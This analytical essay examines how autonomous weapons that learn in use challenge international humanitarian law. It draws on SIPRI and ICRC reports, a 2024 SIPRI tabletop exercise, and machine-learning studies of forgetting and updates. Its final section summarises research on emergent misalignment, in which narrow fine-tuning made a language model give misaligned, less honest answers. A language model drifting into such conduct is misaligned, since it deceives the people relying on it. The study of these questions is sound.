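SIPRI's next report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), argues that lawful use depends on three abilities. People must be able to reliably foresee whether a weapon's effects would break the law, administer its operation in line with the rules on attacks, and trace what it did back to the people responsible.

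Of the three reports, this one is the most specific about learning. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac consider weapons that partly set their own parameters "during or after each mission" from data collected in the operation. They also mention target-recognition systems that are retrained between operations, so their discussion covers ordinary retraining as well as learning in use. They ask whether states would need to keep reviewing such weapons in the field.

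Several states, including Austria, Germany and Switzerland, had already said that a weapon must not learn to override the mission parameters its commanders have set. Such a weapon would be unlawful and would make no operational sense. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac add that learning short of this "has not yet received the attention it deserves".

Bounded learning falls almost entirely below the outer limit. A munition may stay inside its area, stop on time and attack only what it classifies as a troop carrier, while the range of vehicles it classifies that way slowly changes without it overriding any order. States can easily agree on the outer limit, since hardly anyone wants a weapon that disobeys its commander, but it does not settle the difficult cases.

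According to the report, some states and experts think that a software change requires a new legal review if it alters the weapon's behaviour in a way that affects how the law applies. By that test, a change in target recognition would normally need a review, while a small change in steering often would not. The test works well when engineers install an update, because they know when the software changed. If the weapon learns in use, somebody must discover that its behaviour has changed before anyone can apply the test.

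Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac also note that if a user alters the target profile during a mission, it may be hard to say whether the original attack is continuing or a new one has begun. A new attack would presumably require new assessments of distinction, proportionality and precautions. They are discussing a deliberate change by the user. If learning changes the profile during the mission instead, there is just as much reason for a new assessment, but the user may not know that one is needed.

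The report also describes how a state might try to escape responsibility for an unlawful strike by pleading *force majeure*, meaning that an unforeseen event beyond its control made it impossible to meet its obligations. A state cannot use this plea if it has assumed the risk of the event. A state that fields a weapon designed to change in use has arguably assumed at least some of that risk.

Reviewers can approve a system with conditions attached, rather than approving or refusing it outright. Practitioners told SIPRI about these "yellow-lighted" reviews. A condition could restrict what a weapon may learn, just as it can restrict where the weapon may operate, but reviewers would need a way to check that the restriction worked.

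### One word for different things

UNIDIR's three senses of predictability do not line up neatly with the terms that the ICRC and SIPRI use.

| What someone wants to know | Holland Michel | ICRC | Boulanin and colleagues; Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does it fail? | Not one of his three senses | Reliability | Reliability |
| Does it still perform as it did in tests? | Technical predictability | No separate term | No separate term |
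| By what process does it act? | Understandability | Predictability, narrow sense | The user's understanding of the system |
| What will it do here? | Operational predictability | Predictability, broad sense | Reasonable certainty (2020); ability to foresee (2021) |
| What will the consequences be? | Predictability of effects | Predictability, broad sense | Reasonable certainty (2020); ability to foresee (2021) |

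The most confusing overlap is in the third row, where knowledge of a weapon's inner process is "predictability" for the ICRC but closer to "understandability" for UNIDIR. An opaque model with a long and steady record is therefore technically predictable in Holland Michel's sense but unpredictable in the ICRC's narrow sense. Two diplomats could both demand "predictable" weapons and disagree about whether a weapon using that model qualifies.

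The word "consistent" raises a similar problem. A weapon that is reliable in the ICRC's sense must consistently do what its makers intended, while a technically predictable weapon need only perform as it did before, whether well or badly.

When a weapon learns, its reliability and technical predictability can move in opposite directions. If learning cuts a munition's failures from ten in a hundred to five, the munition becomes more reliable but less technically predictable, because its performance no longer matches the tests. A legal reviewer could then correctly object that the test results are out of date, even though the weapon has improved. The ICRC has no separate term for this problem, which may be why its argument about online learning relies on the broader idea of unpredictability.

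### Which controls work on a weapon that learns

Boulanin and colleagues recommend their three kinds of control partly because these "are not tied to specific technologies" and so could also govern future weapons. They did not work through how the controls would apply to weapons that learn in use, which are a good test of that claim. The munition discussed earlier hunts troop carriers along ten kilometres of road for half an hour. A version that learns in use might fly home when it finds none and adjust its recognition software after each flight.

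The limits on time, area and number of strikes are the least affected by learning, because they rely on a clock, a position fix and a count of warheads rather than on the recogniser. As long as learning cannot alter the components that enforce these limits, the officer can still state the worst case, which is one explosion somewhere along this road within this half-hour. The limits also restrict the data the munition can learn from on any one flight.

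These limits do not restrict how far the model drifts over many flights. Forty missions of half an hour add up to twenty hours of learning, even if every mission keeps to its limit. Engineers would need a further control to contain the drift, such as a cap on the total change or a return to a saved version after each flight. Returning to the saved version would discard most of what the munition had learned.

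A limit on target type is much less secure. The officer still selects "troop carriers" from a menu, but the model determines which shapes count as troop carriers, and the model has changed. The assumption that everything matching the profile is military by nature may likewise have been true of the profile that engineers tested but be false of the current one. The limit is more secure if the profile is a fixed, measured quantity such as a band of radar frequencies. A no-strike list still works if it consists of map coordinates, but not if the munition has to recognise a hospital or an ambulance from its appearance.

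Continued learning can also undermine some fail-safes but not others. A fail-safe that triggers when the munition leaves its area will work whatever the model has learned, but one that triggers on a malfunction may not, because the onboard checks detect no fault when a recogniser confidently mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. The ICRC suggests a fail-safe that deactivates a system when it enters an unknown environment. The component that judges whether a place is unfamiliar would have to stay frozen. If it also learned, repeated flights would make it classify strange places as familiar, and the fail-safe would trigger less and less.

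The most robust way to control the environment is to have no civilians in it. If there are none on the road, a change in what the munition identifies as a troop carrier hardly matters to them. Boulanin and colleagues also describe a more modest measure, which is to exclude only those civilian objects that might fit the target profile. This requires the user to know the profile. Soldiers might close the road to lorries but not buses because the tested version sometimes mistook lorries for troop carriers and never mistook buses for them. If the munition has since begun to confuse buses too, it may attack the ones the soldiers let through.

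Human supervision also remains partly effective when a weapon keeps learning. An operator can still stop the weapon whatever its recogniser has learned, provided the link works and there is time. But the ICRC says supervisors need "predictive control", meaning enough knowledge of how the system will function to judge when to intervene. An operator who trained on last month's version may see the munition turn towards a bus and assume that it will turn away, as the earlier version always did.

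Boulanin and colleagues' evidence suggests that people monitor a system less carefully the more reliable they believe it to be. If learning improved the munition's average performance, operators would probably watch it less closely just as their knowledge of it was going out of date. Supervision is already difficult with systems that don't learn. After American Patriot air defence batteries were involved in two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003, their commander asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

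Adding supervisors helps, but even a few munitions can require many people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a staffing rule from Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, N = V + P + 1, where N is the number of people needed, V is the number of vehicles, P is the number of payloads on them, and the extra person is a safety officer. Four munitions with one warhead each would need nine people. The formula has no term for staff to check what the munitions have learned since their last flight.

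Requiring a person to approve each target would help more, because learning would then change only what the machine proposes. But a weapon that needs real approval for every strike is no longer autonomous. Boulanin and colleagues warn that if the operator approves the proposals without scrutiny, the system is in effect an autonomous weapon.

The claim that the controls are independent of technology is therefore about half right. Controls that work without the model, such as a time limit or a restriction to empty sea, apply to a learning weapon almost unchanged, but those that rely on knowing what the model will recognise were in effect designed for a model that stays the same. Because learning weakens both target profiles and informed supervision, short missions, small areas and the absence of civilians have to compensate. This favours using the weapon in simple, controlled places, where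 a fixed model is most likely to work well and learning is least useful.

Engineers could avoid some of this by letting the munition adjust only its steering, so that its target profile stayed as tested. Its operators would then be less sure exactly where the warhead would land, so the tested limits on steering would have to be tight enough to keep a near miss from reaching the houses beside the road.

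## SIPRI's 2024 exercise with two imaginary loitering munitions

The controls that the ICRC and SIPRI proposed in 2020 can offset some of a weapon's unpredictability, but how much is a matter of judgement. On 22 and 23 January 2024, SIPRI gathered 25 military lawyers and government policy advisers in Stockholm, together with selected experts from civil society, universities and the ICRC, and asked them to make that judgement about two imaginary loitering munitions. SIPRI researcher Laura Bruun published the results that August in a report on a "two-tiered" treaty, which would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Such a treaty has growing support among states.

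### The two munitions

Participants spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. They discussed each munition in two rounds. In the first, they simulated a weapons review. They could call the design permissible, permissible with limits or impermissible, or ask for more information, and they marked whether their reasons were legal, ethical, operational or political. In the second, they received a mission and used a form based on the 2020 control measures to choose restrictions for it.

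The Alpha-100 targets tanks and other armoured vehicles. It can circle over 20 square kilometres for up to two hours, and its armour-piercing warhead has a blast of only about three metres. Its infrared cameras and laser sensors measure an object's shape, heat and height, and it uses hand-written rules to compare the readings with a library of enemy vehicles. The library contains no civilian objects, so the munition cannot recognise a bus, for example.

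The Beta-100 attacks soldiers in trenches. It carries 1.5 kilograms, circles for up to 20 minutes and uses deep learning, a form of machine learning with large layered models, to find people who are visibly armed and in uniform. According to its specification, it does not attack if it detects someone with arms raised above their head.

Both munitions are mainly for places where radio links fail, so nobody could call off a strike. SIPRI wrote two variations of each.

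| Version | Target | Method of recognition | Accuracy in good conditions | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-100 | Tanks and armoured vehicles | Hand-written rules | 85% | Empty combat zone |
| Alpha, variation 1 | The same | Machine learning | 95% | Countryside between two villages |
| Alpha, variation 2 | Also pick-up trucks with gun turrets | Machine learning with added criteria | 88% | Highway that civilians normally use |
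| Beta-100 | Armed soldiers in uniform | Deep learning | 85% | Mountain trenches |
| Beta, variation 1 | Particular senior officers | Facial recognition | 85% | Cities |
| Beta, variation 2 | Civilians taking a direct part in hostilities | Deep learning applied to weapons, posture and emotion | 85% | Places that are hard or unsafe to enter |

None of the six versions learns in use. Participants discussed such learning, but they had no specification of what the weapon could change about itself or by how much.

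Exercises like this bring out people's reasons well. People debating autonomous weapons in general tend to picture different machines, but when they discuss a munition with a known warhead over a known road, they have to identify the detail that worries them. The exercise is much weaker evidence of how widely people hold a view. SIPRI chose the participants, and Bruun reports that "most" or "about half" of them took a position but gives no counts. Most participants were IHL lawyers, which she thinks pushed ethical and human rights concerns into the background. She also warns that better-resourced participants can prepare more thoroughly, and that debating limits on a weapon can make the weapon seem acceptable. The exercise provides no evidence about how real weapons perform, because SIPRI invented the accuracy figures.

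### Accuracy and trained models

Many participants thought 85% accuracy was too low for any use. Others first wanted to know how the munition would fail, and could accept it in some settings if it hit bare ground in the remaining 15% of cases. Participants agreed that a weapon with an accuracy of 50% or less would probably be indiscriminate in any setting.

The participants who asked about failures had the better approach, because a single accuracy figure can hide very different mistakes. Charles Trumbull, a law professor who took part in the exercise, later gave an example in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). His imaginary munition recognises 99% of armoured vehicles but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. If it examined every vehicle in an area with ten school buses for each armoured vehicle, roughly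 half of its "targets" would be buses, though the same fault would harm nobody in an area without buses.

Trumbull would fly the munition at night, when school buses are empty, and keep it 500 feet away from schools. These precautions work only while the munition keeps making the mistakes its testers found. Precautions can also conflict. The Beta-100's accuracy falls from 85% to 65% at night, so a rule against daytime flights, meant to protect civilians, could make it worse at recognising soldiers.

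In the first Alpha variation, machine learning raised the accuracy of target recognition from 85% to 95%. About half the participants still considered machine learning off-limits for this purpose, arguing that users could not understand so complex a process well enough to anticipate and control the consequences. The other half thought strict limits on the time and area of an attack could compensate for the added unpredictability.

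However, the variation changed more than the method of recognition. The new munition could tell tanks from buses, and it would deactivate itself if it detected a civilian object within 20 metres of a possible target. SIPRI also moved it from an empty combat zone to a place where civilians might be present. It is therefore hard to attribute the split to machine learning alone, although the reasons people gave show what they disliked about machine learning.

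Participants also split roughly in half over traceability, the ability to trace a strike back to the people responsible. One group wanted to prohibit the machine-learning version because investigators could not reconstruct how it chose a target. The other replied that IHL does not require anyone to explain an algorithm's calculations, and that clear roles and limits on use would be enough to establish responsibility. That reply is fairly strong for a fixed model, since a state can record who labelled the data, approved the model and launched the weapon. But no person approves each change if the weapon keeps learning in use. A state could still hold responsible whoever authorised the weapon to learn, but would find it harder to show what that person should have foreseen.

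### Near-agreement on learning in use

Participants disagreed about machine learning in general, but they largely agreed about models that keep learning in use, and came closer to agreeing on a prohibition here than for any other option in the exercise. Bruun writes that "most" participants considered online learning for target recognition inherently impermissible because it was unpredictable. She adds that "everyone seemed to agree" that a weapon which learns after activation would be off-limits in any context, because its users could not reasonably anticipate its behaviour and effects.

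The two statements differ in scope and in how many people they cover. A ban on online learning for target recognition would not apply to a munition that adjusts only its steering, but a ban on all learning after activation would. States drafting their own rules on self-modifying weapons would have had to choose between the two.

People who accepted a trained model rejected one that kept training. Their reasoning about how to compensate for errors suggests this was because an officer can set limits that offset a known error rate, but not one that may have changed since the last test.

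That objection is strong against open-ended learning, but Bruun's description of online learning makes it hard to tell whether participants would also have rejected bounded learning. In a box on machine learning, she notes that developers "freeze" the learning algorithm after training in most known military examples. Otherwise, she writes, the system might learn something it is not meant to learn or do something people do not want, and this is "usually referred to as 'online learning'". Because this definition already includes the failure, it leaves little to debate, and Lundgren and Wood's objection to prejudicial definitions applies here too. The participants were also considering a weapon that might change its parameters without its users' knowledge, but engineers could design a munition that reported every change or changed only between flights.

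The newer *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapon systems) would make it easier to ask about such designs (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026). Its scenarios specify the mission but not the weapon. Each has variables, such as civilian presence or the reliability of intelligence, in favourable, adverse and uncertain versions. Users can apply a scenario to an existing weapon or work backwards from the mission to the technical requirements. Working backwards, they could ask how far a recogniser may drift before the mission becomes unlawful. The compendium leaves all legal conclusions to users, so two states could reach different answers from the same scenario.

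### How tolerable uncertainties add up

Bruun groups the uncertainties in the exercise into three kinds. The system is less predictable if it uses machine learning to recognise targets. The target is less predictable if it is not military by nature, such as a pick-up truck that fighters may have returned to its owner since the launch. The environment is less predictable if civilians may be present. Many participants could accept one kind of uncertainty if the other two were under control, but most considered a scenario with more than one kind problematic or impermissible.

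A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose at most one civilian vehicle could appear during a flight, with a 2% chance on a closed road and a 50% chance on an open one. If it appears, a munition that looks only for tanks has a 2% chance of mistaking it for a target. A munition that also looks for pick-ups with turrets has a 20% chance, since civilian trucks can carry objects of a similar shape. Multiplying the two chances gives the risk that the munition attacks the vehicle.

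| | Looks only for tanks | Also looks for armed pick-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Closed road | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 250 |
| Open road | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |

A commander might accept the risk in any cell except the last. Opening the road multiplies the risk by 25 and widening the target profile multiplies it by 10, so doing both multiplies it by 250. Compensation works because the two chances are multiplied together, so if one is very small, the product stays small even if the other is fairly large.

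Suppose the munition started out looking only for tanks but learns in use, so its chance of mistaking a civilian vehicle for a target may have drifted to anywhere between 2% and 20%. On the closed road, the officer knows that the risk is between 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 250. On the open road, it is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and where it falls in that range could easily determine whether the attack is lawful. Without any upper limit on the drift, the officer knows only that the risk even on the closed road is no more than 1 in 50, the chance that a civilian vehicle appears at all.

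The uncertainties also interact. The Alpha-100's accuracy falls from 85% to 65% in cluttered surroundings, and places with civilians tend to be cluttered. Multiplying an error rate from an open test range by the number of vehicles in a town would therefore understate the danger.

Counting uncertainties is useful as a warning but too crude to serve as a rule. The second Alpha variation has all three, and every participant wanted much stricter controls on it, but a minority still thought attacks on military pick-ups could be permissible in the right place. Participants split equally over the Beta-100, even though the trenches in its scenario were in an unpopulated combat zone. Critics argued that sensors cannot recognise surrender and injury because both depend too much on context. Defenders replied that the user assesses whether soldiers are still lawful targets when activating the weapon,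 and that the law tolerates some delay before the strike. No participant accepted the second Beta variation, which infers a civilian's hostile intent from posture and emotion.

### The test of human agency

Bruun found that nearly all these judgements rested on the premise that targeting decisions belong to people. She proposes a two-tier treaty based on human agency, which she defines as the ability of a weapon's users to reasonably anticipate and control its behaviour and effects. The first tier would ban designs and uses that undermine this ability in all circumstances. The second would set out what users must know and do to keep it. "Users" here include the people who program the weapon, label its data and test it, as well as commanders and operators. SIPRI has since taken up human agency in a toolkit for policymakers, developers and users, published jointly with the University of Southern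 Denmark. But SIPRI still describes the choice of what to ban and what to restrict as a matter of debate.

The test is more practical than a general demand for predictability because it comes with a list of what users should know. They should know what will trigger a strike, how often the weapon fails in different surroundings, how well it separates true matches from false ones, and how and on what data its developers trained it. They should also have up-to-date information about civilian movements around the target area.

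The word "reasonably" is the test's weak point, because people can accept the test and still disagree about what it requires. Many participants thought control meant being able to cancel an attack until the last minute. They would allow weapons without this feature only in very narrow cases, such as an attack on a large, stationary military installation with no civilians nearby. Others thought constant supervision was desirable but not legally necessary, as long as users could exercise judgement about the situation.

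The test applies to the munition that hunts troop carriers along ten kilometres of road. Suppose its recogniser adjusts itself after each flight, but only within a range that engineers have tested. In their tests, every version in that range finds at least 85 carriers in 100 and mistakes at most two lorries in 100 for carriers. The officer does not know which version is on the launcher, but can plan for the worst one, much as for a fixed model with those scores. Nobody can be sure how the munition will treat a particular lorry, but that is also true with a fixed model. Participants who would accept the fixed model with limits on time and area therefore have little reason to reject this munition, provided the worst-case figures are correct for the road where it will fly.

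Those figures do not satisfy everything on the list. The munition's training data now includes whatever it saw on earlier flights, so its users would need a record of those flights and someone who could interpret it. Learning between flights at least gives them time to inspect the munition or restore an earlier version. If it learned while flying out of radio contact, they would have to rely entirely on the limits.

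The test is hardest to apply when users can anticipate a weapon's effects but not its behaviour. A munition with one warhead and a recogniser that can change without limit may attack almost anything it sees, but over an empty stretch of sea it can do very little harm to civilians. Bruun's definition requires users to anticipate both effects and behaviour, so read strictly, it rules out this use as well. That agrees with the participants' view that learning after activation is off-limits in any context. But if the purpose is to protect civilians, the logic of compensation supports restricting where such a munition may fly rather than ruling out its use.

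## Experiments on what an update does to a model and to its user

SIPRI's exercise could not show how much an update changes a real model. Researchers have measured this in image classifiers, language models, simulated robots and radar classifiers. None of their experiments involved a weapon, but they are directly relevant to the concern that a learning system may no longer match its test results or what its users know about it.

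### Forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills when a network trains on new data alone. Each training step reduces the error only on the current examples. If those are all new, nothing prevents the parameters from changing in ways that ruin the model's performance on the old ones. Such changes are common because the same parameters are used for many categories. Training also raises a new category's score relative to the others whenever that category is the right answer, and the score of an old category that no longer appears in the data never recovers.

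The experiment closest to a weapon's task taught a classifier to recognise new radar waveforms, and a munition that homes in on radar emissions might need a similar skill. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos, 2026) compared 18 methods of teaching the classifier, with funding from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The classifier learned 54 waveforms in ten batches of five or six, and the researchers then tested it on all of them. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of true examples the classifier finds with the share of its answers that are correct. These are some of the results when the classifier saw each example only once.

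| Way of learning | Batch known | Batch unknown |
|---|---|---|
| New data only | 21.2% | 0.4% |
| Penalty for changing important parameters | 51.3% | 0.4% |
| Replay of stored old examples | 59.1% | 33.1% |
| Best combination of methods | 66.2% | 41.1% |
| Old and new data together | 68.1% | 69.8% |

"Batch known" means that someone tells the classifier which batch a test signal belongs to, so it chooses among five or six waveforms. In the harder test, it must choose among all 54, which is closer to what a weapon would face. Training on new data alone left the classifier little better than guessing in the easier test and almost useless in the harder one, because it forgot the earlier batches. In the easier test, its score on a batch fell by an average of 47 points from when it learned the batch to the end of the sequence.

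The penalty is especially relevant to bounded learning because it is a soft limit on how far the model's parameters may move. After each batch, the method estimates how important each parameter is to the old waveforms. It then adds λΣI(θ − θ*)² to the error, where θ* is a parameter's old value, I its importance and λ the strength of the penalty. This more than doubled the score when the batch was known and made no difference when it was not. The penalty restrained the parameters that mattered most, but the new waveforms still displaced the old ones in the final choice. Limiting how far the parameters move therefore does not necessarily prevent large changes in the model's behaviour.

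Forgetting can be dangerous as well as inefficient. If a munition learns to recognise several new enemy vehicles and forgets what a bus looks like, it will still assign the next bus to some category, possibly one of the enemy vehicles.

Replay worked much better. The classifier kept 5,120 old examples, about 1% of the training data, and mixed them with the new ones. Most replay methods needed about 35 megabytes in all, which even a small munition could carry. When the batch was known, the best combination reached 74.2% accuracy with five passes over each batch, slightly above the 73.0% from training on everything together. So a model can learn in sequence and keep its old skills. But when the batch was unknown, a gap of about 24 points remained even after five passes.

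Battlefield conditions would probably be harder than those in the experiment. The signals were synthetic, although one of the four datasets had passed through real transmitters and receivers. Every new example had a correct label, and the experimenters told the classifier when a waveform was new. *Optical-Guided Neural Collapse for SAR Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning* (2026), which covers targets in radar images, points out that real updates usually have few labelled examples, while many methods assume plenty. Decoys add another difficulty. *P-SER* (2026), a method for adding new classes to a radar target recogniser, includes a component for telling ships from reflectors, but extending it to all target classes is still future work. On the other hand, adding categories is a severe test, and a munition that only adjusted its existing categories to new light or terrain might forget less.

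The way a model learns also affects how much it forgets. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply the right answers, and training makes them more probable even if the model was very unlikely to produce them before. Reinforcement learning makes the model's own successful answers more probable, so it mostly builds on what the model already tended to do. *RL's Razor* (2025) compares the two methods in dozens of language models and simulated robot controllers, and reports that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting for the same gain on the new task. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) studies robot models that turn images and instructions into movements. These models kept nearly all their old skills when trained on one task after another with reinforcement learning, but forgetting returned when the researchers used supervised fine-tuning instead.

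In *RL's Razor*, the best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's outputs had moved from the old ones, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the old and new models give to each possible output. This suggests limiting the change in a model's outputs rather than in its parameters. The evidence isn't settled, though. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a study of a language model with three billion parameters, starts from the observation that this divergence does not fully predict forgetting. It also found that reinforcement learning adapted the model more slowly. A weapon could hardly use reinforcement learning in combat anyway, because the method works by trial and error and each trial would be a strike.

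### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also lose the capacity to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, gave image classifiers a long series of small tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. The tasks did not get harder. Early on, the networks classified up to 88% of new images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they were learning about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

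One cause is that units go dormant. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is below a threshold. If training pushes a unit below its threshold for everything the network receives, the error no longer depends on that unit's parameters, so further training cannot reactivate it. Over a long training run, more and more units go dormant. The remaining weights can also grow so large that a training step of the usual size hardly changes them.

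Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk on a floor with constant friction. With a standard learning method, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed every attempt, although nothing in its surroundings had changed. A tester who examined the robot at its best would have found that it walked well, but could not have predicted from that result how further learning would affect it. A successful test of a weapon that learns in use is therefore evidence of how it performs after the amount of learning the test covered, but only weak evidence of how it performs after more.

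The most successful remedy in these experiments, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny proportion of little-used units to random values at each step. Combined with a penalty on large weights, it let the robot keep adapting each time the experimenters changed the friction. This is one of the better demonstrations that learning in use can be worthwhile, since a controller frozen after learning the first level of friction would have had to cope with all the others. But random resets would cause two weapons with identical experience to end up with different parameters, and an investigator could not reconstruct those parameters unless each weapon had also recorded its random numbers.

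Larger networks seem to lose plasticity later. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) examines language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. In these models, the delay grew more slowly than model size, and plasticity loss occurred even when the mix of training data stayed the same.

This matters more for weapons that last longer. A munition that destroys itself in its first successful attack may never learn for long enough to be affected, but a reusable drone might, and so might a shared model that collects experience from a whole fleet.

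### Better on average, worse on particular cases

An update can introduce new errors without destroying a whole skill. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a "negative flip" as a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and a "positive flip" as the reverse. The change in accuracy is the share of positive flips minus the share of negative flips. In a hundred cases, a gain of five points could therefore mean five repairs and no new failures, or twenty repairs and fifteen new failures. This is why the invented munition that got worse at type-B vehicles could still score higher overall.

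*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains that negative flips occur because training minimises the error over all cases and does not constrain any particular one. Two models with similar error rates can fail on quite different inputs. The paper also warns that an update can make a model easier to fool with manipulated inputs that the old version resisted, which is a concern if an enemy uses decoys. In image classifiers, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), flips typically occur near the boundary between two categories, where a small shift of the boundary is enough to change the answer. Vehicles under nets, behind trees or in an unusual colour are probably close to a boundary much of the time.

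An update can improve a model overall and still make it wrong in many cases it used to get right. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) trained simple classifiers on 200 examples and then new ones on 5,000. The new classifiers were always better overall, but in the worst instance, predicting deaths in hospital, the new classifier was right in only 40% of the cases the old one had got right. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports rates of negative flips above 60% for some updates of language models, with more flips where the update brought a smaller gain.

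In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied real releases of open language models. Average accuracy rose by between 4 and 20 percentage points in their five main pairs of old and new versions. But on two programming benchmarks, every update broke at least one in twenty of the solutions that used to work. On the larger benchmark, each update caused between 17 and 40 new failures among 121 to 296 formerly correct solutions.

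These updates replaced one finished model with another, often after extensive retraining. A weapon that adjusted itself slightly after each flight would presumably produce fewer flips per update, but it would update much more often, and nobody would benchmark each new version between updates.

Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs that could identify a flip as it happened. On multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence worked fairly well when the researchers already knew which questions the old model had answered correctly. In comparisons of a flip with a non-flip on the main test, confidence was lower for the flip 82% to 85% of the time. Without information about the old model's answers, which would also be unavailable for a weapon in the field, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, where 50% is chance. Other signals did better on harder mathematics and on programming, but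 none was best on every task, and combining them rarely helped.

The researchers then sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This sometimes repaired flips, but it also lost improvements. Only one of the three cases they discuss in detail showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points.

A more cautious way to use the old model would be to let a munition strike only when both its saved, tested recogniser and its current one identified a target. For any given image, learning could then make the munition hold back, but could never make it attack something that the tested version would not have attacked. This limit would hold however many parameters changed. However, the munition could never learn to attack a new type of vehicle, or an old type that the saved version missed, which is much of the reason for letting it learn.

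### How people cope with a changed model

Bansal and colleagues also tested what an update does to the person who relies on the model. They built an online game in which workers sorted objects with the help of an AI called Marvin, which was right 80% of the time. Workers could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or pay for a perfect check, which left them with no gain or loss on that object. The researchers assigned the true answers at random, so nobody could get better at sorting. Workers could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong, for example on blue squares.

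Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some workers, the new errors were a subset of the old ones, such as small blue squares only, and these teams did better than before. For others, Marvin began to make errors on objects where they had learned to trust it. These teams did worse than teams whose Marvin had not improved, at least until they learned the new pattern.

The payments show how this can happen. A worker who knows exactly when the old Marvin fails accepts only the 80 correct answers in every hundred and earns 320 cents. Suppose the new Marvin fails on only 15 objects, all among those 80. If the worker carries on as before, 65 correct answers earn 260 cents and 15 wrong ones cost 240, leaving 20 cents. A newcomer who accepted every answer would earn 100 cents, so in this worst case the worker who knows the old version does worse than one who knows nothing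 about it.

The workers recovered because the game showed them after every object whether they had been right. Crews who operate munitions often get such feedback days later or not at all. Bansal and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem in training, by adding an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old model got right. Up to a point, this made updates much more compatible with what users knew, with little loss of accuracy, but beyond that point accuracy suffered. The method needs labelled examples, so it suits retraining in a laboratory better than learning in flight.

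People may not notice that a model has changed. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) asked 252 people to match faces in photographs from the American Civil War. Each search used one of two face-recognition models, and after every search but the first, participants said whether the model had changed. They were right 48.87% of the time. They reported a change in 57% of cases where the model had changed and in about 62% of cases where it had not. Participants could see how many candidates each search returned, and the average was 378 for the old model and 20 for the new one.

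The better model did not help participants much either. Alone, the new model found 76% of the correct matches and the old one 54%. With the new model, participants identified 63% of the available matches, up only from 56%, and made about as many false identifications as before. They were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task, and every search used a different photograph or model, so results varied between searches even without an update. A trained crew that uses one system daily would have a better chance of noticing a difference between the models.

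Telling users about an update solves only part of the problem. Mohanty and colleagues also followed ten regular users of a photo-identification website who could switch between the two models and always knew which one they were using. The users still formed contradictory theories about how the models differed. One thought the old model used more facial features, while others thought the new one was better at details such as eyes and ears. One believed the old model was slower, although both took the same time.

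Studies suggest that users' early experience of a system has a lasting effect on their trust in it. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants worked with an automated aid whose reliability rose or fell over time. Their trust reflected the aid's initial reliability, not the later changes, even though they received immediate feedback, but their performance did follow its reliability. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) reports that after a handful of confident mistakes by an AI, people became worse at judging when it was right, and began to recover only after about 25 further examples. Few crews will see that many strikes by the same munition. A review of earlier work in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) found that users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse. It also cites evidence that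 simply telling people about an update helps to restore trust after a failure, which may not be desirable if the system no longer deserves that trust.

Little public research has tested whether soldiers can keep up with a recogniser that changes between missions. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* is the closest of these studies to a weapon operator's task, but the automated target-recognition aid it used did not learn. Participants who were told the aid's false-alarm rate trusted it more than those who were not, but they trusted an aid with many false alarms as much as one with few. Giving a crew the latest error figures may therefore raise its confidence without making it more careful about the type of error that has increased. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) describes a system that adapts alongside its user, with a proportionality assessment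 as the example, but it is a computer simulation with no human participants.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Limiting the subject of a weapon's learning, for instance by letting a munition learn only about troop carriers, may not be enough to keep that learning under control. Work on language models since 2025 has found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject can change a model's conduct on unrelated subjects, an effect called "emergent misalignment". *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) summarises the original finding by Betley and colleagues, who saw broad misalignment after training on such things as insecure computer code. It reproduces the effect by fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model, on risky financial advice. The rate of misaligned answers to a set of open-ended questions rose from zero to 40.7%, and the model's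 score on a separate test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

The researchers partly reversed the change by taking a pattern of internal activity associated with honesty in the original model and adding it to the altered model as it ran. Honesty rose above its original level, but the rate of misaligned answers fell only to 20.8% at best. Correcting one measurable symptom therefore did not restore the model that the developers had tested.

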